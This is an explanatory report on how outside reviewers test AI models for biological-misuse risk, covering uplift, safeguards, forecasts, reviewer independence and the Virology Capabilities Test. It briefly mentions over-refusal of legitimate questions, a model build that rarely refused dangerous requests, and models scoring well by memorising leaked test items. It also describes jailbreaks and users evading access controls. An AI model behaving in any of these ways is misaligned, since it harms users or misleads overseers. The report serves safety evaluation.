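# Independent biosafety evaluation of AI models with life-science capabilities

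## AI models in biology and the risk of misuse

In an independent biosafety evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test it for abilities that could help someone cause biological harm. They ask it questions that trained virologists find hard, have it plan experiments, measure how much it helps people in the laboratory, and check whether it refuses dangerous requests. The developer can use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. Most of this testing concerns deliberate misuse, although specialists use the word "biosafety" only for accidents.

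### Three kinds of model

General-purpose models are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from text on a wide range of subjects, including biology, and answer in ordinary language. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of the field for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that scientists use them more as thought partners than for autonomous research. The models pull together the literature on a problem, suggest better experimental questions and present information in a form that suits the researcher.

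A life-science model is a language model that its developer has trained further for biological research. In April 2026, OpenAI released one called GPT-Rosalind for biology, drug discovery and turning laboratory findings into treatments. It connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI offers it only through trusted access, which means release only to organisations or people the developer has vetted. Early users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute.

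Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Before 2020, working out a single shape took months or years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million of them. Other biological models write new sequences. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of viruses unknown in nature, according to Georgetown University's *AI Can Now Bioengineer Viruses. Should We Let It?* These viruses infect bacteria, not people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that 16 of them proved viable in the laboratory.

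An amateur can use a chatbot immediately, but AlphaFold is harder to use. A reporter for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in its database and could do nothing with the result. This difficulty has offered some protection against misuse, but AI agents are reducing it. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, and it can run the specialised software for the user and explain the output in plain words. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the AI developers' industry body, describes agents that may coordinate several biological tools throughout a research workflow. A review that tests the chatbot and the protein model separately could therefore miss what they can do together.

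### Dual use, uplift and safeguards

Research that leads to a vaccine can also teach someone what makes a virus dangerous. Biologists call such work dual-use because the same knowledge or tool can serve beneficial and harmful ends. A Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Harvard's Belfer Center lists faster drug discovery, better messenger-RNA design and individualised cell therapies as benefits of AI tools, but notes that these tools can also reduce the expertise, time and cost of making a biological weapon.

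Dual use makes it hard to tell what a user intends. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company said such users' aims are difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern have ties to significant dual-use research and routinely evade the company's access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help.

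Biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate misuse, such as theft or release of a dangerous agent, while biosafety is the prevention of accidental harm from biological work. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that the two overlap in practice. A laboratory that tracks its dangerous materials and controls who handles them makes theft harder and also keeps the materials away from people not trained to handle them.

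The central measure in the field is uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model compared with what the same person can do with other resources. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who already has the textbook, so researchers usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Uplift also varies with the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice, because that person can ask better questions and judge the answers. A specialist would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

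Some of what biologists know is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Transformer's examples are moving exactly 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it and working out why a routine DNA-copying reaction has failed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats tacit knowledge as what separates two kinds of uplift. A model may help someone describe a design on paper, but carrying it out in a wet lab, where people do physical experiments, is a far larger step, especially for someone without relevant expertise.

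Developers use two kinds of safeguard. A model-level safeguard is behaviour trained into the model itself that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor around the model that blocks or flags dangerous content. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) makes much the same distinction, between aligning models with ethical principles during development and monitoring them in real time to block harmful requests.

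Refusal works only for models that take requests in ordinary language. Chan and colleagues point out that protein and genome models work on sequences and structures and have no representation of what the user intends, so most of their protection has to come from outside the model. That protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and nobody can monitor its use or withdraw access.

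### Three routes to harm

AI models could help a novice misuse a known pathogen or toxin. The worry is that they would add to the small number of people who have both the wish to kill on a large scale and the knowledge of biology to attempt it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Transformer, fears that a powerful model would lend intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that with enough such people one would eventually act. General-purpose models matter most here because using them takes no special skill. Participants at a meeting reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought language models lowered the knowledge barrier for a wider range of users, a risk the organisation calls "diffusion".

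Its counterpart is "amplification", where an expert gets help toward something new. Biological design tools are especially relevant here, since they may extend what a sophisticated group can do. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Kaelber, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, describes how quickly these tools have improved at designing a protein that binds to a chosen target. In 2022 about one design in a thousand worked in real life, and one person could not make meaningful progress in a year. By 2025 about half of designs worked, which puts the task within reach of a small team. The same improvement makes these tools valuable for medicine.

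Designing a binding protein is still far short of creating a pathogen. Chan and colleagues describe a series of separate steps, in ascending order: predicting a structure, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, building a viable organism, and building one with hazardous properties. They found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and experiments had then confirmed it. Even so, most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist needs much less help than someone with no laboratory experience. Chan and colleagues add that insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring, and that a well-resourced state gains relatively little from a model but could do more with a small gain.

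The third route is accidental harm. GovAI argues that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents, although laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI increases the number of people attempting advanced work and the speed at which they do it, so the total risk may rise even if no single experiment becomes more dangerous. GovAI is particularly concerned with "grey zone" actors, such as under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers, who have benign or ambiguous intentions but handle dangerous materials at the edge of the usual safety rules or outside them.

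Accidents are frequent and usually of lower consequence, while misuse is rarer and often more severe, and GovAI does not claim that accidents are the larger danger. The difference affects what reviewers test, because refusal training and request filters rely on signs of malice, and a well-meaning hobbyist shows none. To address this, GovAI proposes that developers ask for proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to a model with high-risk biological abilities. It also proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses, and physical containment standards for autonomous laboratories.

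### The dispute over the size of the risk

No large AI-enabled biological attack has happened, so people rely on indirect evidence when they argue about the risk. Much of the disagreement is about which obstacle has been holding attackers back.

AI could raise the risk of misuse by providing information, even when that information is already public. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting everything synthesised, and hunting for the pieces oneself and probably failing. Experiments support him. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited training perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks, and Chan and colleagues note that these novices were far more accurate than a comparison group with the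 internet alone. The sceptics' earlier argument, that AI could not change much because the information was already public, now looks weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk beyond what internet access allowed, and cited a US national commission that reached the same view in January 2024.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also argued that information alone does no harm, because somebody must still physically make, test and release something. This second argument has held up better. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina makes the same case in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), writing that AI speeds up reading, prediction and design, but that growing and handling pathogens will remain physical work for the foreseeable future. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial of 153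 novices in a real laboratory, which found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models on its core tasks. Robots have not removed the obstacle either. Teran describes commercial automated laboratories as able to run particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher handles, though some experts expect continuous cycles of AI design and automated testing to remove this obstacle within two to five years.

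It is unclear how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is. Leading models now outscore virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments, which SecureBio wrote to probe hands-on knowledge. The result shocked Götting's team at first. They then considered that people may call this knowledge "tacit" only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of practice to tie them together, whereas a language model can. If so, the barrier is partly one of information. Chan and colleagues cite a recent analysis which contends that the field has overstated the barrier. They also caution that a high score on written questions does not establish that anyone could carry out an experiment from start to finish, and the 153-novice trial showed how wide that gap can be. However, the trial's models are now well over a year old, and Teran records meaningful gains on biological tests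 from two models released in April 2026 alone.

Even if a model could teach laboratory skill perfectly, an attacker would still need materials and organisation. Kaelber argues that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. History suggests that organisation and motive also matter a great deal. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, as Transformer observes, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. But Götting notes that researchers understand the operational side of such attacks less well than the laboratory side, and most evaluations test only the laboratory side. AI agents already handle planning and logistics well in some fields, so organisation may not stay as hard as it has been.

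The biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally, objects on different grounds. In an essay that Belshaw quotes at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Wilke argues that viruses face a trade-off between how lethal they are and how easily they spread. Nobody has done the basic science needed to overcome this trade-off, and Wilke sees no reason to think an AI could skip the experiments. Wilke therefore thinks an attack that kills millions is nothing to worry about for at least a few decades, but accepts that someone may one day cause harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing hundreds or a few thousand people.

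That concession shows how much the two camps are arguing about different threats. Wilke's trade-off is an argument against the designed supervirus, but it has much less force against the risk of an accident or of a novice copying something that already exists. Wilke's own example of a near-ideal pandemic virus is COVID, which killed many millions. Kaelber criticises both extremes, arguing that talk of civilisational collapse justifies unrealistic remedies and that dismissing the risk breeds complacency. Kaelber holds that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that once took more expertise, but that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, so the best defence is the capacity to fight pandemics of known viruses. This reading seems to fit the public evidence best, but that evidence is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that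 key findings about malicious actors and the obstacles they face stay confidential to prevent misuse, and that the dangers often rule out direct testing.

### What forecasters expect

Decades of incident records are available for estimating the risk of cyberattacks, but no such database exists for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that estimates must rely on experts reasoning about attacks that have not occurred. Researchers have tried to make that reasoning more rigorous by asking many people the same precise question and publishing the spread of answers.

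In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers then asked how this estimate would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

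The experts also thought that precautions would lower the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they assumed that developers had hardened their models against attempts to get round refusals and that the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

In a more recent survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the 153-novice trial came out. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, but the middle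 half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, against 5% of those without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk, presumably because skill is one of several obstacles.

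GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* provides a third estimate, based on a model rather than a poll. It combines historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It assumes that, with AI, the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points, and that AI also helps them plan an attack. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

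Forecasters in both surveys gave a low starting risk and expected it to rise by a factor of two to seven if AI abilities grew as specified. Bridget Williams worked on both surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. The condition that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5% had been met by April 2025, yet the later panel still gave a starting risk of 0.3%. The two panels were not identical, but one explanation is that forecasters stopped treating a test score as a good sign of danger once a model had achieved it. They had some reason for that caution, because experts had expected models to take much longer to do well on the virology test, and then greatly overestimated how much the models would help novices in the laboratory. Virologists' forecasts of the laboratory result were the least accurate, and superforecasters came closest.

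Broader questions produce higher estimates. In late 2025, the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the chance of a high-consequence biological event caused by human bioengineering before 2030 at 7%, or a little under 2% a year over four years. That question includes epidemics among animals and plants. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. Their panel of 272 AI experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%, or 12% if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Catastrophe there means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate is not a forecast of bioterrorism, because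 a cyberattack could meet that definition without any biology.

Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. A person can hold that view and still put the yearly chance of a large epidemic well below 1%.

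### Who reviews the models

An independent reviewer is a body outside the developer that tests a model and controls its own methods and conclusions. The groups listed in Turner (2026), *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, fall roughly into three kinds. Non-profit evaluators include SecureBio, which writes tests and runs them on new models, and Active Site, which ran the trial with 153 novices. Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CSIS, a Washington think tank, urges CAISI to test biological design tools as well in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Research institutes such as RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security study the risk more broadly, and RAND has also run experiments on whether language models improve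 attack plans. As of September 2026, developers' consultations with US federal officials about these risks were voluntary.

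## What makes a review independent, and what access it needs

The developer of an unreleased model decides whether outsiders may test it, which versions they receive and how long they have. It may also pay some of their costs. Evaluators have begun to write rules to keep that power from influencing their results. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, issued one such standard and checklist, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models, founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and its own principles for reviewing models build on the standard.

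### The rules reviewers set themselves

AEF-1 covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. On access, SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for another without filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received, and says in its public report if it thinks the access was too limited to judge some ability or safeguard. These rules bind only the reviewer, so SecureBio cannot make a company provide the versions it asks for.

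SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of running the tests and accepts no funding for other reviews. It promises to disclose the arrangement in every public report and refuses any payment that depends on the results. It also gives no AI developer organisational or financial control over its work.

SecureBio chooses the methods, interprets the results and writes its own public report, which it aims to publish alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Developers can still give useful advice, because a reviewer who sets up an unfamiliar model badly will underestimate its capabilities. When SecureBio reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept the final say over its methods.

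A test also loses its value if its questions end up in a model's training data, since the model can then score well from memory. SecureBio therefore keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shows to nobody outside the organisation, and regularly compares a model's scores on these tasks with its scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks other people have seen may have learnt those tasks rather than the biology. SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are distinctive runs of characters, in its tests to make leaked copies easy to find.

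These precautions matter because developers are also SecureBio's customers. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the organisation's previous year, reports that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers. Its contracts forbid companies to train on any part of a test. When it runs private tests for a company, it withholds the answers and reports only summary scores, so that the company cannot train its model to pass individual tasks.

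Openness is harder in biology than in most fields, because a full account of a test could help an attacker. Specialists call true but dangerous information of this kind an information hazard, and SecureBio withholds it. To decide what qualifies, SecureBio checks the material against a set of topics it thinks models should refuse to discuss, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove a result because it is unflattering. Whenever SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Readers still have to trust SecureBio about the missing material, but the developer, which has an interest in a good result, does not decide what to leave out.

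Government evaluators accept a similar limit. In guidance summarised by the UK's AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding details of sensitive biological datasets and of ways to bypass safeguards.

### Which versions of a model a reviewer needs

A test result describes one version of a model, set up in one way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) makes this point in the plan for its working group on biological evaluations, which counts prompts, tools and safeguards as part of the system under test. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with three levels of protection. All came from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its development), so differences in their behaviour mostly reflect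 the safeguards.

The production version, with every safeguard switched on, shows what an ordinary user would get, including how often the model refuses legitimate questions. But it reveals little about the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model could have answered. A strong safeguard can also keep reviewers from noticing a weak one.

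In the filters-off version, the developer disables the filters around the model but leaves its trained refusals in place. A reviewer can then see whether the model would still refuse if someone got past the filters. Using this version, SecureBio found that an early build of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one class of dangerous request. Every production version refused such requests throughout the review, so a reviewer with access only to production versions would have missed the fault.

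Testing the filters-off version also matters because developers may disable filters for approved users, an arrangement known as trusted access. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that evaluations have largely focused on the standard public release and have covered trusted access less consistently. Results for the public version may not apply to approved users, some of whom have the training to make good use of a model's answers.

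The helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", has neither filters nor trained refusals. Testing it comes closest to showing everything the model can do, and therefore what a person could obtain if every safeguard failed. It does not show what the public would get from a release whose safeguards work, so it is a poor guide to the risk from that release.

SecureBio's review of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, shows how much the choice of model version can limit a review's conclusions. SecureBio tested two checkpoints with the filters off and the trained refusals in place. On a written virology test, the newer checkpoint refused nothing, so its score was a reasonable measure of its knowledge. But it refused so often on most tasks in a test of protein design by AI agents that SecureBio could conclude little from the few remaining attempts. Refusals also made it hard for two of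 SecureBio's three expert testers to find the limits of the model's knowledge in their own specialisms. A helpful-only version would have avoided this problem.

SecureBio also could not determine how well GPT-5.5 would refuse after release. The model refused fewer hazardous prompts than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but the two scores are not directly comparable. GPT-5.4's score included the effect of its filters, while the filters were off throughout the GPT-5.5 review.

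### The timetables for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.5

SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks from first access to final report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model | 0 |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, close to those it plans to launch | 11 |
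| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its findings | 37 |

The second round of testing is the most useful feature of this timetable because it let SecureBio confirm OpenAI's fix. SecureBio reported the weak refusals early enough for OpenAI to supply a corrected version, and still had a week to test the updated versions before its final report was due.

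The last stage left less time, as OpenAI released the model four days after it received the final report. Four days is long enough to postpone a launch or adjust a filter, but probably too short to retrain a model and test it again. If SecureBio had found a serious new problem in the final week, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model with a known fault. SecureBio's account became public 15 days after the release.

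SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran four written tests, a test of refusals and two sets of agent tasks. Three of its scientists, all with doctorates, also spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, so it remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards. It did not attribute this gap to a lack of time, but eight days is little time for both a full set of ability tests and a determined attack on a model's safeguards.

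The two periods are not quite comparable, because the April dates cover only the access and the autumn dates run to the delivery of a report. Even so, SecureBio had access to more versions of GPT-6.2 Astra than of GPT-5.5 and had a chance to retest, and it could answer questions that it had to leave open for GPT-5.5.

Reviewers can partly make up for a short testing period by choosing their tests well. France's national evaluation institute advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to start by working out which results would matter to a decision. The AI Security Institute also summarises this guidance.

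### Government evaluators

A public body does not need a developer's money, but in Britain and the United States it still needs the developer's cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing leading models before release. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, an arrangement that the paper describes as having come under threat. The institute also does research with developers, and recently signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. Such partnerships may help its staff better understand the models, but they also give the institute another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose products it may test.

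The American arrangements are harder to judge from outside. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking abilities. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not released the text. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it covered biology, or on what terms developers would supply their models.

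SecureBio does some of CAISI's biological work under contract. Mueller and Donoughe list this contract, for biological research and development, among SecureBio's achievements of 2025, along with a share in a contract to supply biological evaluations to the European Union's AI Office. These contracts give governments access to scarce expertise, but a government's evaluation and SecureBio's own may then use the same questions or experts. If they do, agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it appears.

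### How far the independence goes

SecureBio's funding and work tie it closely to the industry it reviews. In 2025 it received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Mueller and Donoughe also report several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the developers' own Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio also carried out evaluation projects with leading developers and supplied them with training datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering out harmful material before training. It may therefore review models whose training data it helped filter.

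SecureBio says its reviews are independent because no payment depends on its findings, no developer controls its work, and it discloses who paid. The ban on conditional payment prevents a developer from paying for a good result, but the wish to keep a customer may still influence an evaluator. Disclosure has also been uneven. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, which predates the current version of its principles, gives the dates and test settings but does not state whether OpenAI contributed to the costs.

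*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, proposes a stricter rule, that evaluators who work inside a developer's offices should have no other significant commercial business with the company. The signatories include a member of SecureBio's staff, who signed in a personal capacity. SecureBio does not claim to meet this condition in its ordinary reviews, and its licences and data work might breach it, depending on what counts as significant.

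Two proposals would keep developers from paying their reviewers directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No reviewer would then depend on a single customer, although the industry would still supply the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that companies either run the tests themselves or select the outsiders who do. A common fund alone would not change who selects the evaluators.

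Critics have also found gaps in AEF-1's rules on personal ties. One question on its checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about past years too; *PNAS*, for example, covers the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a review of Anthropic by METR, another independent evaluator, in which one member of the team was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR answered no to the checklist question. It appears to have disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report, so the problem was the checklist more than METR's candour.

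Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. If a competitor holds shares in the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose this but need not withdraw. SecureBio's own rule closes this gap by excluding control by any AI developer. It does not address Bak-Coleman's further complaint that the people who fund evaluators may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

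The prospect of future access may influence reviewers more than money does. A reviewer who embarrasses a company may not be invited to test its next model, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. Developers also decide when outside testing is suitable. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise, "where appropriate". Reviewers reply that they can publish what they find and state what they could not test. The GPT-6.2 Astra report is some evidence that this works, since SecureBio published an unflattering finding. But OpenAI had corrected the fault before the launch, so publication did the company little harm. A better test would be whether a reviewer published a serious fault that the developer had declined to fix.

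The signatories of the Forum's letter want firmer protection, including safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unwelcome finding. They would also limit redaction to a fixed period and to specific purposes, such as protecting intellectual property, privacy or public safety. Nobody has to accept these terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

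The letter also calls for access equal to that of a company's own senior risk staff, which would go well beyond a few days with some test versions. There are security reasons for caution about this. A Google-supported study by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, examined the security risks of different types of access and set out controls that could make wider access safer. In biology, someone who stole a helpful-only model would gain the model's abilities without any of its protections.

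Regular testing after release partly addresses the problem of short windows. SecureBio announced in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that it now regularly tests the refusals of released models, having found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. This can reveal safeguards that weaken after launch. It cannot replace testing before release, when the developer can still hold a model back, and it does not give the reviewer a helpful-only version.

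Assessors can get longer access before release. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside assessors in a pilot scheme. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

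The pilot still falls short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but welcomes it as a valuable step that nobody forced OpenAI to take. Apollo Research had itself cautioned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such reviews "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. The pilot covers whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work. SecureBio is not among the four assessors, none of which specializes in biosecurity.

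## Question tests scored against human experts

In the simplest test a reviewer can run, the model answers a fixed set of questions, and the reviewer marks the answers against a key and compares the score with those of other models and human experts. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, found that such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They valued these tests as the only evaluations that outsiders could easily compare across companies and over time.

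### How SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to find out whether a model could give a virologist the advice that a colleague often gives when an experiment fails. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

For SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists averaging almost six years of research experience submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, since a high score might otherwise only mean that the model knew what anybody could look up. The process left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

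SecureBio also left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining material is standard in beneficial research. The VCT therefore measures how well a model can troubleshoot experiments, and a high score does not mean that any particular answer is dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum reports in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that it supported the test through the AI Safety Fund. AI companies have thus helped pay for a test used on their own models, although SecureBio wrote it.

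### Marking and the expert baseline

Each VCT question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must pick out the true ones. It gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its public report on that model's tests and safeguards. Guessing true or false at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000, compared with one time in four on an ordinary exam with one right answer out of four.

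This rule gives low scores even to people who judge most statements correctly. Suppose every question had six statements. A virologist who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, would get only about 22% of the questions completely right. Someone who judged 92% of the statements correctly would score about 61%. Those totals are close to the scores of the average expert and GPT-6.2 Astra, respectively. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the real questions vary in length and their statements are not independent. But it shows that a model with nearly three times an expert's score does not have three times the expert's knowledge.

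The human scores come from 36 virologists. SecureBio gave each of them questions from areas they had named as their specialisms, and they could use the internet. Their mean score was 22.1%. A chart in SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra puts the expert baseline at 21.6%, probably because that figure is a median, since the report compares the model with the "median human expert". The half-point gap is too small to affect any comparison with current models.

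No expert answered the whole test, so SecureBio compares a model with each expert on the questions that expert answered. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists, and GPT-5.5 beat all of them. This method can produce odd results when an expert answered only a few questions. On World-Class Biology, another of its tests, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert but one, who had answered only two questions.

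### How fast scores have risen

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. The table gives SecureBio's results on the full VCT for some later models.

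| Model | Released or tested | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
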